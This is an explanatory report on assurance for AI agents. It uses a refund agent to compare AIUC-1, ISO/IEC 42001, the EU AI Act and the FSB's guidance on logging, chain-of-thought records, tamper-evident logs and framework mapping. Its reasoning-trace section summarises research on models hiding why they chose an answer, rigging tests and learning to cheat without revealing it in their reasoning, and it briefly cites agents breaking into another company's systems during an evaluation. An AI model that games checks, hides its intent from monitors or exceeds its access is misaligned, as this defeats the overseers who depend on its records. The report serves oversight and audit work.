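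AIUC-1's data requirements mostly cover who can see the data, where it goes and when the vendor deletes it. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001, the standard's list of reference controls, also covers how an organisation acquires and prepares data for its AI systems, the quality of that data and its provenance (where it came from and what has happened to it since). Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The provider must also examine the data's origin and possible biases. AI Governance Handbook's *Privacy, Data Governance, and Security* connects Article 10 with documenting each dataset's composition, collection and maintenance.

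AIUC-1 has little to match this. E017, which is optional, mentions data provenance as an example. D001, which covers invented answers, has a mandatory control on validating sources of information. The omission makes some sense, because most agent vendors buy a model and never see its training data.

However, vendors choose the documents their agents look up. Suppose the retailer shortened its returns period from 30 days to 14 and nobody replaced the old policy in the agent's database. Even if the vendor encrypted that document, isolated it from other customers and restricted access to it perfectly, the agent would still promise shoppers 30 days. Article 10 wouldn't clearly help even if the agent were high-risk, because the document isn't training, validation or test data. The ISO control on data quality comes closest to covering this case, since it extends to data that an organisation uses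 to operate a system. A vendor that has implemented it should be able to say who checks the agent's documents and when they last did so.

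## Logs and other records of what an agent did

Finding out what the refund agent did within its access limits requires a record. On 9 March a customer, Ms Okafor, complains that her refund for a broken lamp never arrived, although the agent told her on 3 March that it had sent the money. The vendor's engineers discover that the agent paid $42 to a Mr Lind, who hadn't contacted the shop. How much more they can learn depends on what the vendor's software recorded at the time.

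### What the records are for

To reconstruct the mistake, an investigator needs the whole sequence: the message, the order the agent looked up, the payment it requested and the payment software's response. AIUC proposed to the FSB that financial institutions use a common way to classify incidents, based partly on the source of the failure, such as the model, the data, a tool, human oversight or malicious use. A record showing only that $42 went to the wrong person would not be enough to identify the source.

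An auditor checking whether the $50 cap worked in March needs the amount of every payment, every request the software rejected, and a dated record of the cap. She can ignore the conversations. Completeness matters more to her than detail, because a missing payment might have exceeded the cap.

A customer who contests a decision needs a plain explanation of the facts and the rule behind it. If the agent had refused Ms Okafor because the returns period was over, she would need to know which delivery date it had used before she could object that the parcel came late. She would not need the model's version number. The retailer would also have to remove other customers' details, such as Mr Lind's, before showing her any records.

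### One refund, field by field

An execution record is a log of what an agent received, did and caused. The sample below has invented entries and mostly follows the fields that AIUC recommended to the FSB. That list leaves out the time, the origin of the request and the model version, but a HITRUST logging requirement includes all three.

| Field | Entry | What an investigator can't tell without it |
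|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 14:02:31 | Which settings were in force |
| Requester and origin | Ms Okafor's account, website chat 7719 | Whether an impostor made the request |
| Agent and permissions | Refund agent 2; can read orders and pay up to $50 | Which agent acted, and whether it had the authority |
| Model and prompt version | Model version 6.1, prompt 14 | Whether the mistake followed an update |
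| Input | "My lamp arrived broken, please refund order 10482917" | Whether the customer gave the wrong number |
| Retrieved content | Order 10482971: one kettle, $42, Mr Lind | Whether the agent had the information to notice the mistake |
| Tool call | Pay refund, order 10482971, $42 | What the agent asked for |
| Checks | Eight digits: passed. Under $50: passed | Which safeguards ran |
| Human approval | Not required | Whether a person could have stopped it |
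| Result | Accepted; $42 sent to Mr Lind's card | Whether the money moved |
| Reply to customer | "I've refunded your lamp" | What the customer believed |
| Consequence | Complaint on 9 March; $42 not recovered | What the mistake cost |

The full record shows what caused the error. The agent swapped the last two digits of the order number, retrieved an order for a kettle, and missed that the customer had asked about a lamp. The payment software then checked only the length of the order number and the size of the refund. The system lacked a check that the order belonged to the person asking.

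Without the row on checks, the engineers might assume that an ownership check existed and had malfunctioned, or they might rewrite the prompt without adding the missing check. If the input were also missing, the vendor could tell the retailer that Ms Okafor typed the wrong number, and nobody could refute it. If the retrieved content, the tool call and the result were missing as well, the main evidence left would be the agent's reply, which is false.

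The HITRUST requirement calls for a log of everything that enters and leaves the model. Such a log would capture the agent's tool calls, which the model issues as outputs, and usually their results, which it receives as inputs. But it could easily miss the payment software's checks and a supervisor's approval, because these happen outside the model.

Records are harder to follow when one agent gives work to another. *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (2026), a blog post about OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, describes a log in which a parent agent's instructions to a sub-agent appear only in encrypted form. According to the post, only OpenAI's servers hold the key. A developer can see that the parent delegated something, but can't tell whether it gave bad instructions or the sub-agent carried out good ones badly, and so doesn't know which part of the system to fix.

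### What AIUC-1 requires a vendor to log

E015 is the main logging requirement. myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, an unofficial copy that predates the July 2026 text, marks it as mandatory for every kind of agent. E015 has two core controls. E015.1 covers recording system activity, such as inputs, processing steps and outputs, in enough detail to investigate an incident. E015.2 covers storing the logs, including setting a retention period, limiting who can read them and removing sensitive data.

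Requirement D003, which restricts tool calls, also has a control on recording them. Requirement E009 covers monitoring of third-party access, such as when a supplier's engineer connects to the agent's database. The July text mentions alerts for third-party access that looks unusual.

Two of the measures that would help an investigator most are supplemental. One is a record of the full execution chain, which links a customer's request to every resulting step, tool call and sub-agent. The other is tamper-evident storage (E015.3), which makes it possible to detect that someone has altered, deleted or reordered entries.

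A certified agent may therefore have one log of messages and another of payments that can be matched only by time. An engineer could do this by hand for a quiet shop, but it would be close to hopeless on the busiest shopping day of the year, with hundreds of refunds a minute. For a single agent with three tools, putting the chat number on every entry solves most of the problem and takes almost no extra work. Leaving the full chain optional is harder to defend for a system of several agents that can move money.

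The typical evidence for E015 is also modest. Once every twelve months, an auditor may see a screenshot of the logging configuration or a few sample entries, which show that logging was switched on. A better test is for the auditor to pick twenty refunds from the retailer's bank statement and ask the vendor to reconstruct each one. Picking them from the log would miss any refunds that the software never recorded.

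The retailer will probably not hold these records, because the agent runs on the vendor's servers. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the consultation AIUC was replying to, advises financial institutions in this position to secure timely information from vendors by contract. The purchasing manager could ask for the complete record of any disputed refund within, say, five working days. She should also ask for the settings in force at the time. The FSB reports that some large banks keep an inventory of their agents that lists the tools each can use and the guardrails around it. Anyone reading a log entry that names "refund agent 2" needs a dated version of such a list to know what that agent could do at the time.

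### Whether to record the model's reasoning

Many models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. An investigator would want to read it because the record above shows that the agent overlooked the kettle but not why.

The FSB's June consultation listed "chain-of-thought logging to help explain outputs" among the records that financial institutions may keep for generative AI, alongside prompt versions and model settings. AIUC objected that a verbatim trace could give false assurance about how an action came about, since the consultation's own second annex acknowledges that a model's displayed reasoning may not reflect the steps it actually took. AIUC added that storing the trace could expose private, privileged or proprietary information. It recommended keeping execution records instead, with optional summaries of the model's reasoning that readers treat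 as unverified.

Experiments testing the faithfulness of such reasoning support AIUC's main premise. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option C. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%. The other traces gave a plausible argument for the answer but left out its real cause.

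Evidence also supports the FSB's suggestion. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to look for cheating by a coding agent, such as rigging the tests its program had to pass. The second model caught much more cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions. However, when the researchers penalised the agent for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it eventually learned to cheat without writing about it.

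These results are compatible because a model can take a hint without writing anything down, but it has difficulty carrying out a complicated plan without writing out its reasoning. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) supports this. A trace is therefore more likely to expose a six-step scheme to move money than to explain why an agent swapped two digits. Vendors have since replaced the models in all three studies, so the percentages are out of date, but a vendor shouldn't assume that its current model is more faithful unless someone has tested it.

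A trace's contents are better evidence than its omissions. If the refund agent wrote "the order is for a kettle, but customers often confuse products", the engineers would have a good lead, which they could test by rerunning the request with a different product. If it wrote that it would pay despite a rule against it, they should be alarmed. But a trace that never mentions a customer's foreign name is poor evidence that the name made no difference. To find out whether it did, a tester has to send pairs of requests that differ only in the name.

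AIUC is right that a reasoning trace can't replace an execution record, and its compromise of keeping the trace as an unverified supplement is better than discarding it. The supplement may contain less detail than the FSB had in mind, because several model developers give customers only a summary of the reasoning. But instructions that one agent sends another belong in the execution record even if the sender's reasoning stays private, because they are messages that cause actions.

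The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that the revisions included changes on agentic AI, documentation and transparency. The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, adds that the FSB dropped a recommendation to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and instead said firms should recognise that agents "do not reason like humans". That warning is about agents misinterpreting their goals, so it doesn't settle the dispute over traces, and neither article mentions how the revisions affected chain-of-thought logging. The practices are voluntary, so a bank that keeps good execution records could decline to log reasoning whatever the final wording.

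### Making a log tamper-evident

An engineer who lost the company a lot of money by raising the refund cap to $5,000 for an afternoon might want to delete the log entry that recorded the change, though hardly anyone would forge a log over Mr Lind's $42.

A hash chain makes the deletion visible. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and finding a different text with the same code is practically impossible. The software calculates a code for each entry from the entry itself and the code before it:

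hash of entry 500 = H(entry 500, hash of entry 499)

If the engineer alters or removes entry 500, its code changes, so the codes of entry 501 and every later entry no longer match. But an engineer who controls the whole log can recalculate all the later codes in seconds. He can also cut off the end of the log, and the remaining codes will still match.

Only someone with a secret key can digitally sign a log entry, but anyone can check the signature. An engineer without the key therefore can't replace an entry convincingly. The vendor still can, because it owns the key, so signatures alone are little help to a retailer who suspects the vendor.

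The remedy is to give the latest code regularly to somebody outside the company. If an outsider receives it every hour, the vendor can't rewrite anything older than an hour without contradicting the outsider's copy. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposed a format for this, in which an agent's operator signs each record and an independent "Evidence Custodian" registers it. The document is an internet-draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the body that writes internet standards, and it expired on 15 October 2026. It is useful as a design, but a buyer can't demand compliance with it as a standard.

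These techniques protect an entry once it exists, but they can't show that the approved software wrote it or that the software was following the approved policy. TRACE, the Linux Foundation's hardware-attestation standard, is meant to provide that evidence. According to Poireault, a TRACE record links an agent's environment, the software that ran, the policies applied, the classification of the data and the tools used. A feature of AMD's processors encrypts the memory in which the agent runs, so even the cloud company's administrators can't read it. An outside party can then hold the record for safekeeping, much as in Emirdag's design.

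The company OPAQUE developed TRACE with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. To argue for it, OPAQUE cited a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OPAQUE said that written policies and sandbox settings don't by themselves prove which controls stayed in force. OPAQUE sells the technology behind TRACE, but its point is correct and applies equally to an auditor's screenshot of a setting.

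Its chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, goes too far in saying that widespread use of TRACE would let people "prove what they actually did". The payment to Mr Lind would produce a flawless TRACE record, because the approved agent ran under the approved policy and used an approved tool. The record would not prove that the policy was any good, and this one lacked an ownership check. It also would not prove that the person in the chat was Ms Okafor, or show what happened to the money once the request reached the payment company's servers.

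The hardware can also be compromised. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used a cheap device attached to a server's memory to extract secrets from the protected environments of Intel and AMD processors. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, so a shop is unlikely to face this attack. It matters more when the organisation whose honesty is in doubt has that access.

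TRACE is still young. Poireault reports nearly 135,000 downloads of its reference library within ten weeks of its introduction in June. Automated systems often download the same software many times, so this figure doesn't show how many companies use it. Most buyers today can more realistically ask for a signed log whose latest code goes to an outsider every hour.

### What the law requires companies to keep

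Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German technology association, explains that the logs serve three purposes. The first is to capture events that could indicate an emerging risk or a significant modification of the system. Under the Act, the other two are to support monitoring by the provider once the system is on the market and by the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

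The Act doesn't specify which fields to record, except for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Those systems' logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Two standards under development cover AI logging more generally. *prEN 18229-1*, a draft European standard, has sections on which events to log and on storage, retention, protection and privacy. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, which has reached the final-draft stage, sets out common capabilities and an information model for logs.

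Article 19 requires the provider to keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer. Each duty covers only logs under that party's control and applies unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.

The refund agent is probably not a high-risk system, so a recruitment agent is a better example. An employer uses one to rank applicants, and the vendor's servers hold all the logs. The vendor must keep them, but the employer has no logs under its control to keep. Eight months later, a rejected applicant asks for an explanation, which Article 86 of the Act entitles her to in some cases. The vendor may lawfully have deleted the logs after six months, and the employer would struggle to explain the ranking without them. An employer that expects such requests should agree a longer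 retention period with its vendor or keep its own copy.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary, so they can't keep everything for years, even though that would be simplest for an investigator. The catalogue entry for the ISO/IEC standard also mentions balancing the depth of logging against privacy and performance. The GDPR lets a company refuse to erase data that it must keep by law or needs for legal claims. This protects logs that the AI Act requires, but it doesn't justify copying an applicant's whole CV into every log entry when a reference to the stored document would do.

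The refund agent's full execution record contains the customer's messages. If the vendor keeps the logs for a year, it breaks its own promise to delete every support chat after 30 days.

The vendor could delete the message text after 30 days and keep the order number, the tool call, the checks and the result for longer. An auditor could still verify the refund cap, and Ms Okafor could still prove that her money went elsewhere. But nobody could then establish whether she or the agent had got the order number wrong, so the vendor should suspend deletion for any chat under dispute. The vendor could also mask all but the last four digits of a card number with very little effect on an investigation, but masking the order number would make this mistake untraceable.

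Deleting a message from a hash chain also breaks the chain, which is there to reveal tampering. Engineers can avoid this by storing the message separately and putting only a hash in the log, calculated from the message and a long random number. When the 30 days are up, they delete both the message and the random number. The chain stays intact, and the hash left in the log can't be used to work out what the customer wrote.

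## What it means to map one framework onto another

The refund agent's vendor now has test reports, access settings and execution records, and wants to use them for several frameworks. One customer asks about ISO/IEC 42001 and another about the EU AI Act, so the vendor's compliance officer makes a spreadsheet with one framework's items on the left and another's on the right. Each row is a claim about how two items relate, and it can be false. If a row pairs "test the agent for prompt injection" with "estimate the energy used to train the model", anyone who relies on it will bring the wrong evidence to an audit.

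Many mappings are too vague to check. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) points out that mappings often link two controls without indicating whether they are equivalent, whether one helps achieve the other, or whether they merely overlap. The report is NIST's guidance for mapping cybersecurity and privacy documents, but the relations it defines work equally well for AI.

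### The possible relations between two items

Five of the relations come from set theory. The table illustrates them with invented requirements for an agent.

| Relation of A to B | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Keep the agent's logs for at least six months | Retain the agent's logs for six months or longer |
| Subset | Record every tool call | Record every tool call and every human approval |
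| Superset | Test for prompt injection and invented answers | Test for prompt injection |
| Overlapping | Test for prompt injection and invented answers | Test for prompt injection and data leaks |
| Unrelated | Cap each refund | Estimate the energy used to train the model |

"Subset" here refers to what an item asks for, so the smaller item is the easier one to meet. A vendor that records tool calls and approvals has met the demand to record tool calls, but a vendor that records only tool calls hasn't met the larger demand. The direction flips if the mapper thinks about which systems comply:

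if content(A) ⊆ content(B), then systems that satisfy B ⊆ systems that satisfy A

*UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026), which maps three AI frameworks for transport systems, uses the second convention and calls an item stricter when fewer implementations satisfy it. Both conventions are fine, but a reader who confuses them will draw exactly the wrong conclusion about which evidence is enough.

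NIST's guidance also defines a looser relation, "supports". Item A supports item B if A helps to achieve B, in whole or in part. The mapper can add how it helps:

- **Example of.** A $50 cap is one way to limit losses from bad refunds, but the vendor could have a person approve each refund instead.
- **Integral to.** Recording tool calls is a necessary part of keeping an execution record.
- **Precedes.** The vendor has to list the agent's tools before anyone can test them all.

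Two items can also be contrary, like a promise to delete every support chat after 30 days and a rule to keep complete logs for a year.

"Supports" is easy to claim because partial help counts. Staff training, a clear returns policy and a named owner all support accurate refunds, but a vendor could have all three and still run an agent that pays the wrong customer.

### Coverage depends on direction

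Coverage is the share of one framework's items that evidence for another framework satisfies:

coverage of B by A = (items in B that evidence for A satisfies) ÷ (all items in B)

Suppose framework A has four items: assess the risks, name an owner, choose a treatment and review it every year. Framework B has ten items. One is to run a risk management process, and the other nine concern logs, tests and registration with a regulator. All four of A's items relate to B's item on risk management, so someone could truthfully report that 100% of A maps to B. But a vendor that has done everything in A has satisfied at most one of B's ten items, so A covers at most 10% of B.

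Coverage also depends on how finely a framework is divided. If B's risk management item were split into four, B would have thirteen items and A could cover four of them, or 31%, even though the vendor had done no more work.

### Overlap does not carry over

Suppose three frameworks have these items:

- A = {test for prompt injection, log the results}
- B = {log the results, restrict who can read the logs}
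- C = {restrict who can read the logs, encrypt the backups}

A overlaps with B, and B overlaps with C, but A and C have nothing in common. A vendor that mapped A to C through B would claim credit for restricting access to its logs and encrypting its backups when it had done neither. "Equal" and "subset" relationships do carry over through a chain of mappings, if the mapper reads each item the same way throughout. "Supports" is less safe, and Scarfone and colleagues warn mappers not to assume that A supports B in the same way that B supports C.

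Chaining takes little work, but it can produce links that a mapping built with several methods leaves out. *Your ATs to Ts* (Hamer, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) maps security tasks to the kinds of attack on software suppliers that they protect against, and chaining existing mappings was one of its four methods. One chain ran from attacks on unsecured credentials through two NIST documents to the use of automated security scanning tools. The finished mapping lists seven tasks against that attack, and automated scanning isn't among them.

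In *Closing the Chain* (2025), the research paper behind the mapping, chaining produced 2,534 candidate pairs. The researchers kept only pairs that at least three of their four methods produced. Only 235 passed, so at least nine in ten of the chained pairs failed. This isn't an error rate, because some of the rejected pairs may have been correct ones that the other methods missed, but it is still worth reading both ends of a chained row before showing it to an auditor.

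Chaining can work under stricter conditions. *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub* (2026) describes mappings between data models, such as those for buildings, in which each link has a precise logical meaning and software checks it for contradictions. Mappings that were sound in pairs still conflicted when the researchers merged them through a shared hub. Removing one row fixed the buildings hub. In another hub, either of two models could join, but not both. After the repairs, the researchers checked a random sample of eight new links from each hub and found none wrong, although many were too general to be useful. Compliance mappings rarely have such precise links, and hardly anyone checks them in combination.

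### Similar wording and different evidence

Scarfone and colleagues ask mappers to state whether they compared two items' wording, their meaning or the results of carrying them out. These comparisons can give different answers. For example, if one document requires credentials for "users" and another for "individuals", the wording matches only in part, but the meaning may be the same.

For assurance, assessment results matter most when comparing requirements. Suppose two frameworks contain the identical sentence "A person must be able to stop the agent." An assessor for one framework reads the policy that names the supervisor, while an assessor for the other asks the supervisor to stop the agent in the middle of a refund and watches what happens. The vendor's policy satisfies only the first assessor. Requirements with different wording can also be met by the same evidence. One good risk register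 could satisfy both "maintain a risk register" and "identify foreseeable risks and keep the analysis up to date."

Butt and colleagues build this into their method by asking whether one document, produced once, would satisfy an assessor checking either item. If not, the two items can still share a control, but each has its own evidence. They handle data quality this way. The rule is sensible because the vendor avoids building the same safeguard twice but still keeps separate evidence for each audit.

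### NIST's crosswalks to ISO documents

The AI RMF divides its four functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. NIST hosts crosswalks from the framework to several ISO documents. People outside NIST wrote the three crosswalks compared here, each at a different level of detail.

| ISO/IEC document | Author | AI RMF items compared | Items with no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42001, AI management systems | Microsoft | 72 subcategories | 0 |
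| 42005, AI impact assessment | INCITS/AI, an American standards committee | 19 categories | 8 |
| 23894, guidance on AI risk management | INCITS/AI | 4 functions | 0 |

Microsoft's crosswalk, which NIST hosts, is by far the most detailed, but some of its rows are odd. The AI RMF item Manage 2.4 calls for mechanisms to disengage or deactivate a system that isn't behaving as intended. The crosswalk matches it with four ISO items: the system's intended use, information for users, technical documentation, and processes for responsible design. Judging by those headings, the refund agent's vendor could have documents for all four without having a way to turn the agent off. Measure 2.7, on evaluating security and resilience, is matched with seven ISO items, including roles and responsibilities but not verification and validation. The crosswalk does list verification and validation under Measure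 2.6, which covers safety.

The crosswalk also contains clear errors. ISO item B.2.2 is labelled "AI policy" in several rows and "Customers" in another, and B.3.2 is sometimes "AI roles and responsibilities" and once "Management review inputs". In the mislabelled rows, a reader who looks up the number will reach a different part of the standard from one who looks up the label. Govern 5.2 also appears twice, with different matches.

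NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* is coarser but shows its gaps more clearly, because it leaves rows blank. It has no match for any category of the Manage function, which makes sense because the standard is about assessing impacts rather than treating them. It also has no match for the three categories on third-party risks. A vendor whose agent runs on another company's model can see from those blank rows that an impact assessment won't cover that relationship.

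The crosswalk to ISO/IEC 23894 has only four rows, so a vendor can't learn much from it. The copy NIST hosts lists "Recording and reporting" under Map, Measure and Manage. This crosswalk is the only one of the three that lists an ISO clause as having no counterpart in the AI RMF, clause 6.2 on communication and consultation. The lack of a counterpart is debatable, since the AI RMF has a category, Govern 5, on engagement with the people concerned.

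None of these crosswalks specifies how the items in a row are related or what evidence would satisfy them. Under NIST's own mapping guidance, they are "concept crosswalks", which indicate only that two items are related in some way. Scarfone and colleagues recommend this style for pointing people to further reading. They add that anyone who writes such a crosswalk should document its purpose, because readers have no other clue to what each row means, but none of the three includes such a statement.

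NIST's review before listing a crosswalk is also limited. Its rules require the crosswalk to reflect the AI RMF accurately but don't require the same for the other document, and NIST disclaims any implication that either document fully covers the other. The compliance officer can use the crosswalks to find the ISO clauses worth reading, and should then judge each pair herself.

### How 86%, 60 to 70% and 26% can coexist

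Vendors of compliance tools often summarise a mapping in one number. TheArtOfService's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0) vs EU AI Act* gives coverage as 86% at the top of the page and 25.6% further down.

Both figures can be right, because they measure different things. The 86% means that 62 of the AI RMF's 72 items have at least one candidate link to the Act. The 25.6% means that a company with evidence for the AI RMF has already satisfied 11 of the 43 requirements that the site counts in the Act, based only on links that survived a review. TheArtOfService explains this difference itself, but much less prominently than it presents the 86%.

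Some of the candidate links connect items that are only loosely related. One links the AI RMF item on executives taking responsibility for AI risks to Article 47 of the Act, which requires a provider to draw up a formal EU declaration of conformity. Another links keeping an inventory of AI systems to Article 49, on registration, but a vendor can keep an inventory on its own server without registering anything with the EU.

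TheArtOfService's *AI governance* gives the stricter count for three frameworks in both directions:

| Evidence already held for | Satisfies, of 72 AI RMF items | Satisfies, of 38 ISO/IEC 42001 items | Satisfies, of 43 EU AI Act items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | – | 30 (79%) | 11 (26%) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 34 (47%) | – | 17 (40%) |
| EU AI Act | 48 (67%) | 22 (58%) | – |

One company made these judgements with the help of AI, so the exact values shouldn't carry much weight. The pattern is plausible, though, because the Act sets specific requirements for particular systems, and general governance work doesn't meet many of those requirements.

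The denominators also depend on judgement. The figure of 38 for ISO/IEC 42001 matches the number of controls in its Annex A and excludes the main clauses, which contain the requirements for the management system. Butt and colleagues add 17 items from those clauses, for a total of 55. Coverage of the ISO standard by AI RMF evidence would then fall from 79% to 55% if the evidence satisfied none of the extra 17 items, or rise to 85% if it satisfied all of them.

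Counting any link as coverage can make almost any pair of frameworks look closely matched. Microsoft's crosswalk has a match for all 72 AI RMF items, so by the rule that produced the 86% figure, the AI RMF maps completely to ISO/IEC 42001. By TheArtOfService's stricter count, the ISO standard satisfies fewer than half of those items. *AspisAI* (2026), which describes a tool for monitoring compliance with several standards, uses a similarly generous rule. It reports 88.5% coverage because 23 of its 26 selected requirements appeared in at least one group of mapped items.

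Braidwood, whose company sells tools for compliance evidence, writes that an organisation using the AI RMF has about 60 to 70% of "the foundation needed" for the EU AI Act. He doesn't list the items behind the figure or say what it is a percentage of. It might be an estimate of effort, shared topics or documents, so nobody can show that it is wrong, and it doesn't contradict either of TheArtOfService's figures. His mapping is specific enough to check, and it contains an error. It matches "MANAGE 5.0" with the Act's rules on monitoring after a product goes on sale, but the Manage function has only four categories.

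A mapping with a high coverage percentage can also omit the one item a buyer needs. If it covers 95 of 100 items and the other five concern unauthorised payments, the retailer's purchasing manager learns very little about her agent from it.

### How well experts and models map

Mapping requires judgement, so it helps to know how often independent judges agree. Researchers often report this with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

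Hamer and colleagues used four methods to map tasks to the attacks they mitigate: chaining, a language model, a comparison through another framework's list of defences, and a close reading of 106 reports on real attacks. Agreement among the methods was very poor, at 0.1. In 2026, two of the researchers independently judged 437 of the remaining candidate pairs and disagreed on only 26, which is very good agreement (a kappa of 0.85). They used the same definitions and instructions and answered a narrow question, whether a given task mitigates a given attack. This suggests that people can map consistently if they first agree on what a row means, but it doesn't show that an outsider with a different purpose would choose the same rows.

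The language model in that project, GPT-4o mini, gave the same answer as the researchers for 82% of a sample of 150 pairs. However, raw agreement can mislead when most pairs are unrelated. If 90% of the pairs in a sample were unrelated, a program that always answered "unrelated" would score 90%.

In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) of the Japan AI Safety Institute tested models on documents closer to this report's subject. They had five models score the similarity of pairs of AI policy documents on 15 topics, from 0 to 5. Three experts scored two of the pairs. The experts mostly agreed closely with one another, though they gave one pair scores of 0, 2 and 3 on security throughout the AI lifecycle. The models' scores differed from the experts' by between one and two points on average, and one point is the difference between "partial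 overlap" and "largely aligned". Changing the model altered the results more than changing the expert did. However, the experts worked from activities and summaries that models had already extracted, which may have brought their scores closer together.

*PASTA* (2026) reports better results on a related task, judging whether an AI model's documentation complies with articles of several policies. The tool's ratings fell within one point of the consensus of three legal experts in 87 to 94% of cases. The rank correlation between the tool and the experts, where 1 means identical ordering, was 0.76 for whether an article was relevant and 0.63 for whether the system violated it. A compliance officer needs help with both tasks, but the tool was better at finding the right article than at deciding whether the evidence was good enough.

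Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o mini, so these scores probably understate what a vendor could achieve today. A buyer should still ask for a measured rate and the rate expected by chance.

*AppSec Core* (2026), which maps 31 security sources to a common list of objectives for software developers, shows why the chance rate matters. Earlier papers on the project had reported that its automated links agreed with outside references in 100% and 97% of cases. When the project's author shuffled the pairs at random, the same measure gave 98% and 97%. The measure counted two items as agreeing if any of their many links fell in the same broad domain, which would be true of nearly any two items.

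The mappings the author had reviewed by hand did much better on a harder test. In 43% of 138 pairs that NIST had already linked, both items were mapped to the same main objective, compared with 9% of shuffled pairs. The 43% result is good evidence, unlike the 100% result, which was worthless as evidence. It still needs some caution, because one person made all the mappings and had corrected some of them after an earlier run of the same test.

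### Whether mapping is worth doing

The practical reason for mapping is to keep companies from doing the same work several times. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes organisations in which the security team pursues ISO/IEC 42001, engineers use the AI RMF and lawyers read the EU AI Act on their own. Each group keeps its own inventory of AI systems and risk register. If the refund agent gains a new tool, someone has to update three inventories, and one will soon be out of date. Butt and colleagues calculate that, for a transport system, a unified set of 20 documents could replace 37 separate ones, a 46% reduction, and that 80% of the 20 would serve all three frameworks.

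A mapping also gives these groups a shared vocabulary. For example, the lawyer and the engineer might discover that only one of them counts a near miss as an "incident". Scarfone and colleagues add that mapping exposes ambiguous wording and duplicated items in the frameworks, which the writers can then fix.

The savings are mostly theoretical so far. Butt and colleagues counted documents, not hours, and acknowledge that no practitioners have tested whether the 20 documents would pass an audit. They also haven't yet measured whether a second person would produce the same mapping. They used software to confirm that all 154 obligations in the catalogue link to a unified control, but that doesn't show the links are correct. The catalogue cites ISO controls numbered up to A.18, although Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 ends at A.10. One accurate inventory is better than three inconsistent ones even without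 an audit, but a shared document saves work only if assessors for both frameworks accept it.

The main objection to mapping is false equivalence. Dhiman argues that tables matching clauses with articles obscure differences in legal force and subject that no wording can remove. The three frameworks also treat risk differently. Suppose an employer uses an agent to rank job applicants. Under the AI RMF, the employer could assess the agent in context and rate its risk as moderate. Under the Act, the agent is generally high-risk because recruitment is on its list of high-risk uses. A row that pairs "risk assessment" with "risk classification" would hide that the two processes produced different results. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) similarly argues that certification to ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't automatically mean compliance with the Act.

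This is a good objection to unlabelled tables, but a mapping can record differences as well as similarities. Dhiman himself proposes a single library of controls and evidence that keeps the results of each framework's risk assessment separate. Butt and colleagues do something similar for human oversight. The Act specifies how people must be able to intervene, while the ISO standard requires the organisation to document and manage oversight, and meeting one set of requirements doesn't guarantee meeting the other. Butt and colleagues therefore include both sets in their unified controls, so the vendor has more to do than under either framework alone.

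Careful labels in a mapping don't help readers who see only a summary. The compliance officer who made the spreadsheet knows that a row means "supports, in part", but a customer who receives a slide reading "86% aligned with the EU AI Act" doesn't. A purchasing manager can get the missing detail by asking the vendor for the rows about the risks she cares about, with the relation, its direction, the version of each framework and the evidence filled in. If the vendor can't fill in those columns, the mapping is a list of related topics, which may help her find relevant provisions but is little evidence of alignment.

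## A worked mapping for an agent that issues refunds

The refund agent's vendor has three customers who each want its evidence arranged differently. The retailer's purchasing manager uses the NIST AI RMF. A German customer asks about ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. A small bank, which would use the agent to refund card fees, asks about the FSB's twelve sound practices for adopting AI.

The vendor's compliance officer starts with an evidence register. For each risk, the register lists the controls against it, the evidence that they work, and the decision about the remaining risk. She does the mapping last, because she can't judge how evidence relates to an article of the Act until she has the evidence.

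### From the risk to the controls

The officer models her first entry on the refund illustration that AIUC gave the FSB, where the risk is that an agent "attempts an unauthorized refund or invokes the wrong payment tool". This wording wouldn't cover the mistake the vendor already knows about. When the agent sent Mr Lind the $42 that the retailer owed Ms Okafor, it used the right tool and had the authority to issue refunds. The officer therefore writes a broader risk, that the agent pays someone the retailer doesn't owe.

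The control objective needs the same correction. In AIUC's version, the agent can use only approved tools, within the authority and limits assigned to it. The payment to Mr Lind met that objective. She adds that a refund may go only to the account that placed the order, and that the agent needs a supervisor's approval to pay more than $50 on an order. Without these additions, a tester who got the agent to repeat the mistake would have no grounds for failing it.

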